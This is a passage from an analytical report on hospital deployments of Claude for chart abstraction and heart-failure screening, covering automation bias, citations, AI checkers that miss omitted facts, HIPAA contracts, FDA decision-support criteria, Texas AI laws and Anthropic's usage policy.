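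The point at which reviewers see the AI's answer may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own opinion. Lighthouse and the UTMB list both show the software's answer first. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion. Showing the draft first can therefore improve reviewers' judgments on average while making them less likely to reject a wrong draft.

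### Do citations solve the problem?

Both companies can reply that their software cites the patient's record, which makes a wrong answer quicker to detect. Clinicians seem to like this. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, they gave a tool with clickable sources an average usability score of 86 out of 100 and reported that checking took less effort. Clinicians who tested a chart abstraction tool for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) also liked being able to jump to the source, but they were less sure how to tell whether the tool was accurate enough overall because they had no set of correct answers to compare it with.

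Users can like having citations without opening them. The clinicians in the usability study said they checked sources only when they felt a statement needed it. That is sensible, but it depends on wrong answers looking suspicious, and the blood glucose of 128 in the earlier invented example looks ordinary. Carta and Qualified Health could presumably count from their logs how often users open the sources, but neither has published a figure.

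The expected time savings don't always appear. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports no significant saving when physicians used summaries to answer questions about a chart, although 87.5% of them believed the summaries would make them faster. Some stopped using a summary after noticing a minor inaccuracy.

The most worrying result is that physicians sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading a model's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the model's answer before keeping or changing their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions,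 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the model, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the model, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The citations helped physicians reject poorly supported answers, but made wrong answers much more persuasive when a source looked relevant.

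These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the persuasive errors may have come from harder questions. The finding also applies better to some chart questions than to others. An abstractor who opens a dated laboratory result will usually see whether it fits, because there is little to interpret. A question about why a patient went to the catheter laboratory is more like the dermatology questions, because a note can be on the right subject without settling the answer.

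Citations can't reveal a note that the software never retrieved, and adding a second AI as a checker may not help much. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI checkers pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error, along with the transcript of the consultation. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but when a fact was missing they did so in only 50% to 63%, where random guessing would give 50%.

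Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods found only 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6%. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. This supports keeping people in the review process, as long as they can see the source material.

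### HIPAA, contracts and training data

HIPAA, the US law on identifiable health information, lets a hospital share records with a contractor without asking each patient if the contractor is helping with treatment, payment or the hospital's operations. Quality measurement and population-wide searches for patients who need care generally qualify. The hospital must first sign a business associate agreement with the contractor, which limits what the contractor may do with the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. If the contractor passes records to another company, it needs a similar agreement with that company.

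For Carta, the chain presumably runs from the hospital to Carta to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts Claude on Bedrock. The assurance about training data that Anthropic mentions in Carta's story is presumably AWS's general promise to Bedrock customers. AWS promises not to train models on customers' prompts or the models' answers, and not to share either with the companies that made the models. Under that arrangement, Anthropic shouldn't receive the charts that Claude reads for Carta.

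The promise covers AWS and the model's maker, but not what Carta does with the data. Carta's agreements with hospitals determine whether it may keep charts or corrected answers to develop other products, and those agreements aren't public.

Less is known about the Texas deployment. The UT System hasn't published its contract with Qualified Health, and the announcements don't include the main terms on data. There is no public information on which cloud service runs Claude for the heart screening, how long Qualified Health keeps the combined patient profiles, whether it may reuse data after removing patients' names, or who is responsible if the software misses a patient. The ban on model makers keeping or training on data from Qualified Chat may also cover the screening, but no public document confirms this.

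Retention matters more at UTMB than in a typical registry project because the profiles could cover more than a million people. The UT System is a public body, so a request under Texas's public information law might produce at least part of the contract.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean that a company needs its clearance or approval before selling the product. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals is exempt. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a law that is. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

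1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

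The UTMB system probably meets the first two. The FDA treats a written radiology report or a potassium result as medical information, so software can read in a report that a valve is narrowed and still meet them. It would become a device if it measured the valve on the scan itself.

The third criterion also looks favourable. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that offers treatment options for heart failure based on the stage of disease and clinical guidelines. However, software counts as a device if it uses data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict that a heart failure patient will be hospitalised. Suggesting only one treatment, such as starting empagliflozin, could be a problem because exempt software is supposed to offer options. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets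 the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to judge from outside. A link to the kidney result meets part of the FDA's recommendation, but the agency also wants users to have a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also wants missing information to be noted in the output. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software is a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, how independent the validation data were, or what drove the recommendation.

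Qualified Health hasn't published its validation results, but it may show them to UTMB's cardiologists, which is what the criterion requires. Whether the heart failure screening is exempt may also depend on whether fixed rules or Claude decides which patients qualify. Claude's explanation of its decision would be a weaker basis for review than a written rule, because it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The screening seems likely to qualify for the exemption if the company documents it well.

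Time pressure could change that conclusion for other uses. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for urgent decisions under the third criterion, but the FDA still considers urgency under the fourth. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device, whereas a cardiologist normally has time to read the chart before acting on a referral for a narrowed valve.

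Qualifying for the exemption wouldn't show that the system finds most of the patients it should. The FDA recognises that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, but its fourth criterion concerns recommendations that a doctor can see. Software that missed most eligible patients could still explain each of its suggestions clearly. The recommended validation results would reveal these misses only if the company had measured recall.

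Lighthouse probably falls outside these rules, because filling in a registry after an operation isn't a decision about how to diagnose or treat that patient. The rules could apply if a hospital used the same software to warn doctors about complications while patients were still on the ward.

### Texas's duties to review and disclose

Two recent Texas laws affect AI in hospitals, although the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* notes that lawmakers didn't write either one specifically for that purpose. The first, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, took effect on 1 September 2025. It lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. Practitioners must stay within the scope of their licence, obey other laws on AI, review all records created with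 AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients about the use of AI.

UTMB's heart screening fits this description closely. When a cardiologist uses the list to recommend a drug, the duties to review and disclose very likely apply. It is less clear whether they apply to the other patients. If a combined profile counts as a record created with AI, a literal reading might require someone to review a million profiles. A more natural reading is that a practitioner must review the records used in a patient's care, but the Act doesn't define the phrase.

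The second law, HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Providers must clearly disclose AI used in diagnosis or treatment when they first provide the care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. That timing is hard to apply to screening, because many patients on UTMB's list will have started treatment before the software existed. The hospital could tell them at the visit where a doctor proposes the new drug, or give every patient a general notice.

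Under SB 1188, the disclosure can be spoken or written, according to Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare*. It is unclear whether either law requires UTMB to tell people whom the software screened but didn't list. They might reasonably want to know, since the result could affect them too. Anthropic's account of the system doesn't mention notifying patients.

Carta's registry work probably doesn't fall under SB 1188's AI requirements, because an abstractor records past care. The bill as introduced was broader. It applied to AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required an accuracy check before information entered the patient's health record, according to the Texas Legislature. Even that wording might not have covered entries in a separate registry. HB 149's disclosure requirement probably doesn't apply either, because abstraction isn't a service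 to the patient.

Other parts of SB 1188 could apply to both companies. According to Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025), the law covers businesses that collect, analyse, store or transmit protected health information, a definition broad enough to include many software vendors. Covered businesses must keep electronic health records physically in the United States, including records held by a cloud provider, and limit access to people who need the information for work related to treatment, payment or health care operations. Carta would have to consider these rules for any hospital it serves in Texas.

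The law also requires decision tools "included in an electronic health record" to use the patient's biological sex as recorded there. This rule may not apply at UTMB because its cardiologists log in to a separate platform, although Anthropic also says the results appear in clinicians' existing workflows. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one. The limit is $250,000 if a covered entity knowingly used protected health information for financial gain. Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

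### Anthropic's own conditions

Anthropic's usage policy adds its own requirements to these public rules. The version that took effect in September 2025 treats healthcare decisions, diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review Claude's advice before anyone acts on it or passes it on, and the organisation must disclose that it used AI. Anthropic limited these requirements to products that show Claude's output to consumers, so they may not formally apply to software that hospitals buy for their staff.

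Both deployments broadly follow the review requirement anyway, and a registry entry may not count as a healthcare decision. If the policy applies at UTMB, its wording fits the decision to recommend a drug much better than the decision to leave a patient off the list.
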